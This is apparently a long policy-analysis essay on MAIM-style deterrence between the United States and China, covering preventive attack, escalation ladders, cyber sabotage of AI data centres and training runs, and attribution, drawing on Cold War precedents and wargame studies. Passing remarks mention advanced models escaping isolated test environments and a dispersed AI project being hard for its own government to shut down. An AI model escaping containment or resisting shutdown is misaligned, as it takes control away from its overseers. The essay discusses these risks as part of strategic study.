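Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage bids for dominance, and they recommend preserving the conditions that make sabotage possible. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper does not clearly separate the prediction from the recommendation, and the defender who replied to them conceded that it could have been clearer.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees with part of the prediction. It suggests that a regime based on the threat of sabotage may emerge by default, but would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and had the means to sabotage them. The prediction and the recommendation do not depend on each other. Someone who expects China to attack American data centres could conclude that the United States should protect them, while someone who thinks sabotage unlikely could still want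 governments to prepare for it because they have no other way to slow the race.

Delaney argues that the recommendation depends on three things: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, and how good a future shared with China would be. Suppose a slower race would raise the chance of safe superintelligence from 50 to 80 per cent, a shared future is worth 0.8 of one led by the United States, and a nuclear war leaves nothing of value. Racing then has an expected value of 0.5, and MAIM without a war has 0.64, so MAIM is better if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below 22 per cent. If the chance of safe superintelligence were already 70 per cent without slowing down, racing would be better even if MAIM carried no risk of war. Both results assume that racing wouldn't cause a war, which Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute.

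Supporters of MAIM should want remote data centres, imperfect security and war plans for limited attacks on AI projects, while opponents should want hardened sites and a promise of severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both should support research on verification and AI safety.

In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security argued in *Superpowers and AGI* that the United States should prepare for the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) describes this as a call for drills in response to China's AI development. *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal"), a 2026 German news report from WinFuture, goes further and describes him as proposing targeted strikes on the data centres to prevent a Chinese breakthrough. MAIM also involves leaving American data centres open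 to Chinese attack, and it is likely to be much harder to win support for that in Washington.

Neither government appears to have taken a public position on MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of an American deterrence strategy for AI a significant gap, but proposes filling it by threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences against anyone who steals American models or attacks American AI infrastructure. Those threats would discourage the sabotage MAIM relies on. Like MAIM, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) starts from the fear that rivals might attack to stop the United States from getting powerful AI first, but it looks for ways to reassure them.

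China's position is less clear. Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's type of AI will lead to superintelligence. But *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports two Chinese warnings from September 2026. The state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and the internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from isolated test environments. These are milder versions of the two dangers behind the case for MAIM, that a rival will use its AI against others or lose control of it.

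## Crisis stability and preventive attack

MAIM gives both sides a reason to act early. Nuclear strategists worried about a similar pressure in the 1950s, because it undermines crisis stability.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar wants to leave and the householder wants to let him, but each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may think so. Either could fire purely in self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

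Suppose a country would lose 40 units by striking first, 100 by being struck, and nothing if peace held. Striking first carries a loss because the enemy could still retaliate with whatever it had left. If the country waits and thinks it has a chance p of being struck, its expected loss is 100p, so striking first looks better once p passes 0.4. If protection cuts the loss from being struck to 50, the threshold rises to 40/50, or 0.8.

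The rival is making the same calculation, so p also depends on the rival's fear. Suppose each government knows only that the other's cost of striking first lies between 20 and 60, with every value equally likely. A government that puts its own chance of being struck at 0.3 will strike if its cost is below 30, which has a probability of 0.25. Its rival should therefore put the chance of being struck at 0.25, and the first government can revise its own estimate accordingly. The table repeats this step.

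| | Being struck costs 100, fear starts at 0.3 | Being struck costs 100, fear starts at 0.4 | Being struck costs 50, fear starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After two steps | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| After three steps | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the loss from being struck is 100, the probability each government assigns to an attack fades when it starts below one in three and rises to certainty when it starts above that. If the loss is 50, the probability fades even if both governments begin by expecting an attack.

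The effect on stability also depends on what a country protects. Shelters for its cities would reduce the harm from retaliation too, so its loss if it struck first might fall from 40 to 20, and the threshold would fall back to 20/50, or 0.4. Hiding its missiles on submarines would instead raise the rival's loss from striking first. If that loss rose to 90 and the loss from being struck stayed at 100, the rival would strike first only if it was at least 90 per cent sure of an attack. This is one reason why many Cold War strategists welcomed missile submarines and distrusted missile defences.

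### Preemptive and preventive attack

A preemptive attack is a strike on a rival that seems about to strike. A preventive attack is a strike made now because the attacker expects the balance of power to worsen. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), a RAND book written for the US Air Force, separates the two partly because international law may permit a preemptive war but usually forbids a preventive one.

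Preventive attack is much older than nuclear weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, notes that a balance of power normally keeps the peace because outsiders side with the likely loser, but that preserving the balance may call for preventive war when one state is growing too large. Attackers like to present prevention as self-defence. On one influential account, German leaders in 1914 wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger, and let Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame.

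Fears about the AI race mostly concern preventive attack, because a training run is not an attack and does not require a response within half an hour. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, uses "preemptive war" in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues to mean military action to stop a rival from acquiring AI that would be an intolerable threat in the future. This is usually called prevention.

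The case for prevention depends on more guesses than the case for preemption. The rival has to succeed in building the AI, the AI has to make the rival dominant, and the rival has to use that dominance to do serious harm. If each step has an even chance, the probability of harm is 0.125. A loss of 100 then has an expected value of 12.5, less than a loss of 40 from attacking. The attack is worthwhile only if each step is at least about 74 per cent likely. If it removes only half the danger, because the rival can rebuild, each step has to be at least about 93 per cent likely.

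A rival could try to reduce the danger of preventive attack by promising not to abuse a future lead, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In their models, preventive war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. People who expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage describe the AI race as this kind of shift.

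A preventive motive can also produce a preemptive one. If China prepared missiles for an attack on American data centres, the United States might see the preparations and strike the missiles first. Both governments would then be in Schelling's situation, even though the dispute began over a computing project.

### What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

**The Soviet Union, 1945–49.** General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. The United States held back partly because of public opinion and partly because it had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948, too few to be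 sure of winning. It also overestimated how much time it had. In July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

**China, 1963–64.** The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered air strikes and sabotage against Chinese nuclear sites. In July 1963 American negotiators in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, but he showed no interest. Officials who studied an attack expected it to delay China by a few years at best, and doubted that a small Chinese arsenal would change much. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later, using enriched uranium, which surprised American analysts who had expected plutonium.

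In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it began operating, which closed off that route to plutonium. Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991. Defenders of the raid say that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb by then. Critics reply that international inspectors were monitoring the reactor, that it was poorly suited to making bomb material, and that the raid made Iraq's hesitant effort a determined one. Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor that Syria never rebuilt.

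Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. American intelligence first estimated that the attacks had delayed the programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. After the attacks, international inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

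Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their programmes were attacked, whereas the United States and China both have them. The closest of these cases to the AI race are therefore the American debates about attacking the Soviet Union and China, although neither country had a bomb at the time. In both cases, the United States decided not to attack and accepted that its rival would become a nuclear power.

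A delay of a year or two is short for a nuclear programme that lasts decades, but it might decide an AI race in which leads are a few months. This makes an attack on an AI project more tempting than the nuclear record suggests. But the victim may continue in secret, as Iraq did, and inspectors of an AI project would have no equivalent of the missing uranium to look for.

### Studies and exercises on AI

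In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine three scenarios for how AGI might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. The newsletter Import AI lists the paper's four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well a preventive strategy would work, how much it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage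 to last.

These findings come from political analysis of hypothetical cases, so "low" is a judgment rather than a measured frequency. The comparison between the two motives is more useful. One plausible reason for the difference is that a laggard must act on forecasts of AGI's capabilities, whereas a state that already has AGI would know them and might have better weapons because of it. The nearest nuclear precedent is the American monopoly of 1945–49, when the United States had the motive but did not attack.

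The finding also implies that the leader in AI is more likely to attack than it appears in MAIM's usual scenario, where China strikes to stop the United States. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can clearly observe AGI emerging, in which case a government might not know whether it was preventing a rival's monopoly or protecting its own.

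*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to doubt that fear of AI would lead to war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the same complacency may lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Import AI describes a related dilemma based on RAND's findings, in which telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. Keeping them uninformed is a poor solution because they would still find out, perhaps suddenly during a crisis.

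RAND has also run exercises with people who might advise on such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the American president and a facilitator acts as national security adviser. The participants first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

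In both turns, participants had to judge technical claims that they could not easily check, and many wanted the government to build the capacity to check them. Their advice depended on their beliefs about AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended accelerating American AI or countering Chinese progress. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

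Two Moonshots is one of nine scenarios in a series. According to Girven, also of RAND, the series had reached 52 runs of about two hours each, with more than 1,400 player hours. That implies about 13 players per run, so the six runs of Two Moonshots probably involved around 80 people. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

The organisers chose China's budget and deadline, so the exercise provides no evidence that China would start such a programme. All the participants advised the American side, and none had to deal with a Chinese response to their advice. Six runs also can't establish how often real officials would choose an attack. They do show that people given the same facts disagree about what to do because they start with different ideas about AGI, which supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on leaders' expectations. A game with a Chinese team could provide more information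 about escalation, but its designers would still have to decide how well sabotage works, and that choice might determine the outcome.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one. Governments in this "pre-AGI zone" don't know their rivals' capabilities or red lines. Each may mistake a rival's defensive measure for an offensive one and respond in kind, a spiral known as the security dilemma. Kreps compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. She therefore favors moving through it faster, as long as governments and companies can observe each other's progress through published tests, computing use and disclosures about models.

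She also expects AGI, once it exists, to work more like a forecasting system than a weapon. It could simulate how a blockade or a round of sanctions might escalate. Rivals that used compatible simulations might agree on the likely consequences of an action even if they distrusted each other's motives.

Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. Companies already cut corners to keep up, and he notes that outside testing of new models now takes days or weeks, whereas companies once held models back for months. Leading developers also say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. He points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts and strategic thought, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike with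 incomplete information.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about dates. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period to shorten. Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which leaves little to shorten. AI progress since they wrote in 2025 has been closer to his forecast than to hers.

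Even with her dates, speed helps only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose the ambiguous period carries a 2 per cent chance of war each year. The total risk is then 33 per cent over 20 years and about 10 per cent over five. But if racing raised the yearly risk to 8 per cent, the five-year risk would be 34 per cent, and the faster route would be no safer.

This calculation also assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives, which is doubtful. Most of the crises that Kreps mentions happened after both superpowers had the bomb. RAND's finding about monopolies suggests that the first AGI could start a dangerous period, because its owner might want to stop others from getting one. Speed is also unlikely to produce openness. Kreps admits that a state could end up at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress while its rival does not, and a close race makes that disadvantage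 worse. Her proposal for structured transparency is easier to defend than her case for acceleration, and could be useful at any speed.

### Three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that AI could make states more afraid without causing more wars, provided deterrence still works. Wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years despite plenty of hostility. China might not want to stop American AI, because it could copy American advances and apply them more effectively. Espionage would then be much more useful to it than sabotage.

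**Protect and preempt** means making an attack look likely to fail. Governments could defend, conceal or harden AI facilities, or build spares. Most of the cost comes at the start, and protection may slow AI development. Defending only some sites may achieve little, since the attacker can choose the weakest point. Governments could also destroy the rival's means of attack first, but that would risk starting the war they wanted to avoid.

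**Threaten and respond** means deterring an attack by threatening to retaliate. Threatening only the attacker's AI industry might not be enough, since a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own projects to destroy the leader's. American and Chinese nuclear forces probably deter a large missile attack on either country's AI industry. They do much less to deter a small or deniable attack, because the threat of nuclear retaliation would not be credible and the victim might not know whom to punish.

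**Reassure and reward** means making peace more attractive to the rival. Joint research, shared technology or greater transparency could help, as could leaving the leader open to punishment if it abuses its position. The aim is to avoid a situation like Japan's in 1941, when its government expected to lose so much by waiting that it took the terrible gamble of attacking the United States. Mueller doubts that reassurance will work quickly between Washington and Beijing, because actions count for more than words and reputations change slowly.

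Reassurance doesn't have to remove all fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that making rivals somewhat more confident that the United States would not trample them may be enough. In the surprise-attack example, reducing fear from 0.4 to 0.3 turned a spiral towards war into one towards peace.

The three approaches partly conflict. A country can't both protect its AI projects as fully as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce hostility, but it also gives the rival better tools for an attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one approach without damaging the others, such as better ways to identify who carried out an attack and spare capacity with no offensive use. He also advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he accepts that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

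### Resilience as a strategy

Two RAND proposals rely mainly on protection. The AGI Rideout strategy is named after the nuclear concept of riding out an attack, or absorbing it before deciding how to respond. Frelinger and Mueller think the all-out AI race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The strategy relies on resilience and defences against new AI-enabled weapons, and is meant to leave American leaders with as many options as possible.

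The main strength of riding out the transition is that it is useful under many forecasts. A resilient industry would help against ordinary hackers and in a war over Taiwan, even if superintelligence never arrived. The strategy's weakness is that it assumes defenders can find countermeasures in time. If the first state with AGI could produce new weapons faster than others could counter them, the strategy would fail in the case that people fear most.

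Mazarr defines protection more broadly in his Resilient Equilibrium. He expects the development of superintelligence to bring many separate shocks, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen or a system that escapes control. Destroying a rival's data centres would not prevent most of these. His strategy therefore includes protecting power grids and other critical infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and training people to keep essential services working when systems fail. The United States and China would also cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as AI-designed biological weapons.

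Mazarr proposes pledges against attacking AI projects, but he accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for the pledges alone to solve the problem. His plan would also leave both countries building AI as fast as they could, so it might improve crisis stability without improving arms-race stability.

Resilience makes high-cost attacks less appealing, but low-cost attacks can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, an attack that cost 40 and removed half of a danger worth 100 was worthwhile if the danger was at least 80 per cent likely. If the rival's projects were so dispersed that the attack removed only a fifth of the danger, it would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. Covert sabotage that cost 2 and removed a fifth of the danger, however, would be worthwhile if the danger were at least 10 per cent likely. Mueller similarly notes that a small chance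 of success is enough to justify an attack that costs almost nothing.

Resilient AI programmes would also be harder for outsiders to restrain. If sabotage couldn't stop them, rivals could no longer use the threat of sabotage to demand limits, as MAIM intends them to. A project with copies of its model in many protected places might also be harder for its own government to shut down if the AI behaved dangerously.

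Whether resilience would obstruct a voluntary agreement depends on how a country achieves it. A country can declare spare data centres and hardened power supplies so that a rival can count them, but secret data centres would prevent such a count and make the rival more suspicious. The nuclear powers found a compromise with missile submarines, which hide at sea but carry missile tubes that the other side can count in port. A similar arrangement for AI might let countries disperse their chips as long as others knew how many they had.

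Submarines made nuclear limits easier to accept because a country with enough missiles safely at sea gained little from building more. But an AI company with perfectly secure data centres could still gain a great deal from training a better model. Protecting AI projects would reduce the fear of losing everything in an attack, which is one reason to refuse limits, but the commercial and military rewards of moving ahead would remain.

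## Escalation ladders and sabotage

Covert sabotage can be cheap enough to tempt a rival even when an AI project is well protected, so governments need a way to stop a small attack from growing into a war. Cold War strategists described this process as an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions that rivals can recognise as steps.

### Kahn's 44 rungs

The best-known escalation ladder is by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND. In *On Escalation* (1965), he listed 44 rungs in seven groups separated by thresholds.

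| Rungs | What happens | Threshold crossed to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | |
| 4–9 | Shows of force, mobilisation, harassment | Starting a crisis at all |
| 10–20 | Conventional war, nuclear ultimatums, a worldwide embargo | Nuclear war becomes believable |
| 21–25 | Limited nuclear war in one region | Deliberate use of nuclear weapons |
| 26–31 | Isolated attacks on the enemy's homeland | Attacking the homeland |
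| 32–38 | All-out war against military targets | General war |
| 39–44 | Attacks on cities, ending in "spasm" war | Attacking cities |

In 1960 Kahn wrote about escalation as though nobody could control it. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggested that leaders could manage at least the early stages of a nuclear confrontation step by step. Kahn offered the ladder as an aid to thinking and warned against treating it as a template for every crisis.

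The thresholds matter more than the rungs, because both sides can stop at a line they both recognise. Strategists call a strong threshold a firebreak. The use of nuclear weapons is the clearest one, since both sides would almost certainly know if anyone had crossed it.

A state has escalation dominance if it can raise a conflict to a level that hurts its rival more, and the rival can't do the same. NATO feared that the Soviet Union might have this advantage in Europe, which would leave the West to choose between losing a conventional war and starting a nuclear one.

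Stability at the nuclear level can also permit conflict at lower levels, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. If neither side would dare to start a nuclear war, each can back a proxy army or raid a border with little fear of causing one. The U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* applies the paradox to hacking and notes that American cyber forces operate constantly against adversaries, most of which have nuclear weapons. By the same logic, a secure nuclear balance between the United States and China could make sabotage of AI projects more likely.

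Critics thought the ladder gave leaders a false sense of control. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear weapons, calls the Cold War writing on escalation deeply flawed because it relied on rational choice, and people might not choose rationally once someone had used a nuclear weapon. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that Kahn admitted a risk-taker could be unlucky, and added that a nuclear gambler might get no second chance.

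### What a ladder needs

An escalation ladder can restrain rivals only if they rank the steps in roughly the same order, can see what the other has done, and have time to pause between steps. Jacquelyn Schneider, in 2020 slides for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, adds that an agreed threshold needs a definition, consequences and some means of verification.

Rivals can disagree about how escalatory even a conventional weapon is. In 1995, NATO planners attacked a Bosnian Serb air-defence site with cruise missiles because these suited the target, but Serbian leaders, who had not faced them before in that war, saw a major escalation.

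Some recent attacks are hard to place on Kahn's ladder. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked nuclear-capable bombers with small drones launched from inside Russia. The attack could be rung 19, a limited and "justifiable" attack on an opponent's forces, or rung 27, an attack on weapons in the opponent's homeland. Limited nuclear war starts between those two rungs. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm peace research institute, sees the wars of 2025 as evidence that fighting now spreads across air, land, sea, space and computer networks in ways that weaken the old firebreaks against escalation.

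### The ladder proposed for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues include an example of a ladder in their proposal for MAIM.

| Step | What it includes | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's staff and facilities | Routine between major powers |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading a training run | Stuxnet |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupting data centres or their power supply | Blackouts in Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 |
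| Physical strikes | Attacking data centres or power plants | Iranian strikes in the Gulf, 2026 |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI | War |

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to recognise cyberattacks as warnings, but they also value covert sabotage, partly because training runs are unpredictable, which makes an attack hard to notice. These aims conflict, because a victim who blames bad luck has not received a warning.

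The order of the steps is also disputable. The example ladder places the theft of model weights above the threshold for sabotage, although the theft leaves the victim's project running. A government that regarded such theft as ordinary spying could cross the threshold without realising it.

The AI ladder also lacks Kahn's lower rungs, which are mostly words, harassment and shows of force. A state can test a missile in public and still use missiles of the same type later. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that a cyber weapon may lose its value once its owner reveals it, because the target can fix the weakness it exploits. Governments therefore have few ways to show that they could sabotage a project short of doing it.

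### Do cyberattacks escalate?

Research on cyber operations generally finds that they rarely lead to more serious conflict. Schneider and Sarah Kreps surveyed about 1,000 Americans to see whether there is a firebreak between cyber and physical attacks. Schneider's slides in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018) show nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, in which the attacker uses cyber, conventional or nuclear means and causes economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Comparing versions with the same result shows whether people care about the means as well as the harm.

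Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, reports that many respondents would not endorse digital retaliation even for a cyberattack as damaging as an airstrike. However, Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans support retaliation in kind and favour stronger responses as damage and deaths increase.

Wargame experiments also find restraint, but suggest that confidence is dangerous. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game with 580 players to test how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider says uncertainty about cyberattacks made players in her games anxious and slowed them down, while having their own cyber weapons often made them more confident. A government confident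 that its hackers can disable a rival's AI project may therefore be more dangerous than one that fears there are hackers in its own project.

Booth and Reddie ran 394 games with 1,090 players, who each chose an action, heard any threats against it and could then change their minds. Threats stopped planned cyber operations about as often as planned conventional attacks, but players made threats far less often against cyber operations. Threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats.

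Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, attribute the general restraint in cyber conflict partly to secrecy. A government that can deny or ignore an attack has room to de-escalate. Access to a rival's network is also valuable for spying, and an attack may expose it. They see a narrow exception to this restraint where cyber operations threaten systems that conventional or nuclear forces depend on.

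The Stuxnet worm made Iranian centrifuges spin fast enough to break. Physical damage of this kind might have been expected to provoke a war, but none followed. In 2012 Iranian hackers attacked American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco, possibly in retaliation. Stuxnet is an imperfect precedent, though, because it required months or years of reconnaissance and worked only against that target, and because Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten its attackers with.

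None of this evidence comes from a crisis between nuclear powers of similar strength. Michael Fischerkeller's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (Atlantic Council, 2022) makes this objection and concludes that research gives no basis for confidence about such a crisis. Healey and Jervis's *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations let states compete without fighting in calm times but can push them towards war in an acute crisis. The surveys and games are therefore more reassuring about sabotage in an ordinary year than about sabotage during a confrontation over Taiwan.

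### Data centres as targets

In 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a game to test how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects a crisis. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, had to defend an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. One group knew how extensively the rival used AI in its military and government, and the other did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in their early crisis strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But once a conventional war had begun, the group without the information chose harsher conventional attacks.

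Players who knew about the rival's AI also hesitated to attack its large data hubs. These are often beside energy and telecommunications facilities, so an attack might look like an attack on civilians and provoke further escalation. The sample was small, the organisers had scripted the rival's moves, and the game was about AI that supports military decisions, not a race to superintelligence.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre consultancy, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. The strikes disrupted about 60 of its services in the region, according to The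 Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

Iran launched the strikes as part of a barrage against several Gulf states, one day after American and Israeli attacks killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They arose from that wider war, not from an escalating dispute over AI. They show that a country already at war may attack data centres along with other targets, and that cheap drones can disable them. They are much weaker evidence of how the United States or China would react to a strike on an AI training site in its own territory, because these centres were in third countries, belonged to an American company, and supported services such as banking and food delivery.

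An attack on a single data centre can also belong on several rungs of the ladder. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. Schneider warns that militaries now gather data from many sensors in a few central places, including data that could reveal a nuclear launch. An attack meant to stop an AI project might therefore look to the victim like an attack on its nuclear early warning.

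### A failed training run

Suppose an American company's training run fails, and investigators then find that Chinese hackers have been in its network for months. The hackers only wanted to copy research, and the failure was an accident, but the American government doesn't know this.

Suppose officials normally see a 10 per cent chance that such intruders are saboteurs, and that a training run fails 20 per cent of the time without sabotage and 80 per cent of the time with it. If the run fails, the chance of sabotage rises to 31 per cent (0.08/0.26). During a crisis over Taiwan, officials might start at 40 per cent, and the same failure would raise their estimate to 73 per cent. Better engineering can also make an accidental failure look more suspicious. If runs failed by accident only 5 per cent of the time, a failure would raise the normal 10 per cent estimate to 64 per cent instead of 31.

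MAIM could raise the starting figure as well, because it depends on every government knowing that its rivals are ready to sabotage AI projects.

China would find it hard to show that it was only spying. Buchanan and Cunningham explain why in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how hacking might escalate a crisis between the United States and China. Spying on a network and preparing to attack it usually look the same to the network's owner. To make its case, China would have to admit the intrusion, which would help the company remove the hackers. Even an honest assurance would be hard to believe, because hackers who came to spy can later use the same access to attack. The hacking that caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine may have begun as espionage.

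Governments have made this kind of mistake. In 1998, during tensions with Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks, and a senior general worried that they could disrupt a deployment. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

The United States might retaliate because it took the threat seriously, or because the intrusion gave it an excuse. It might also hold back because it considered the harm tolerable or a conflict too damaging. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people in which support for retaliation fell as the government became less certain who was responsible. Doubt about whether there had been an attack would probably encourage restraint too.

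The American government would also have time, because the company could restart from a saved copy of the model. The pressure would be greater if the run were close to a decisive result, or if officials feared that the same hackers were inside military networks. Acton warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that a nuclear power could mistake espionage for an attack on its deterrent.

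If the United States retaliated for Chinese spying by secretly sabotaging a Chinese training run, it would think it was answering in kind. But if China discovered the sabotage, it would think the United States had crossed the threshold first, since China had only spied. If China never noticed, it would learn nothing from the retaliation.

### Washington's ladder and Beijing's

Buchanan and Cunningham found that American policy recognised the risk of a rival mistaking spying for preparation to attack. Chinese writings also recognised that the two are hard to distinguish, but did not discuss how this might cause escalation. Chinese sources are scarce, and official thinking may have changed in the six years since the study. Wargames are a poor substitute for such sources because players may not behave as a government's leaders would. In games described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United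 States is under attack* (2018), players acting for Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically.

The clearest gap in the example ladder for AI is economic pressure, as it has no rung for cutting off a rival's supply of chips. Kahn put a "peaceful" worldwide embargo at rung 20, just below limited nuclear war, because its effects continue for as long as it lasts. Washington may regard export controls as trade policy, while Beijing could consider a complete cutoff more hostile than a cyberattack on one data centre. China might then respond with sabotage that it considered proportionate but the United States considered unprovoked.

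The two governments may also disagree about where they would have the advantage. Some Americans in Kreps and Schneider's survey opposed a long cyberwar because the United States depends more on the internet than its adversaries do. If Washington also expected to lose more from mutual sabotage, it might threaten to treat a cyberattack on an AI project like a missile strike. The threat could deter some sabotage, but it would also weaken the firebreak between hacking and physical force.

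## Seeing a rival's progress and identifying an attacker

A government that threatens to treat sabotage like a missile strike needs attribution, the ability to establish who carried out an attack. Threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, as MAIM proposes, requires observability, the ability to see what a rival is building and how far it has got. A state can have one ability without the other. For example, the United States might watch China build a data centre and still not know who had hacked into an American one.

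### How the United States watched the Soviet Union

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. British and American aircraft gathered more samples over the following weeks, and chemists concluded that the dust came from a plutonium bomb that had exploded in late August. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

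The CIA's forecast of the Soviet atomic test was off by almost four years, but American intelligence detected the test within a week. Rehman recounts in his Modern War Institute essay that some senior officials still refused to believe the American monopoly was over until they saw other intelligence that supported the samples.

Missiles leave no radioactive dust, so before 1960, estimates of their number were mostly guesses. Early that year, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have well over 100 long-range missiles by the middle of 1961. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite that August, and by September 1961 its agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four. The United States was ahead,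 despite the talk of a "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.

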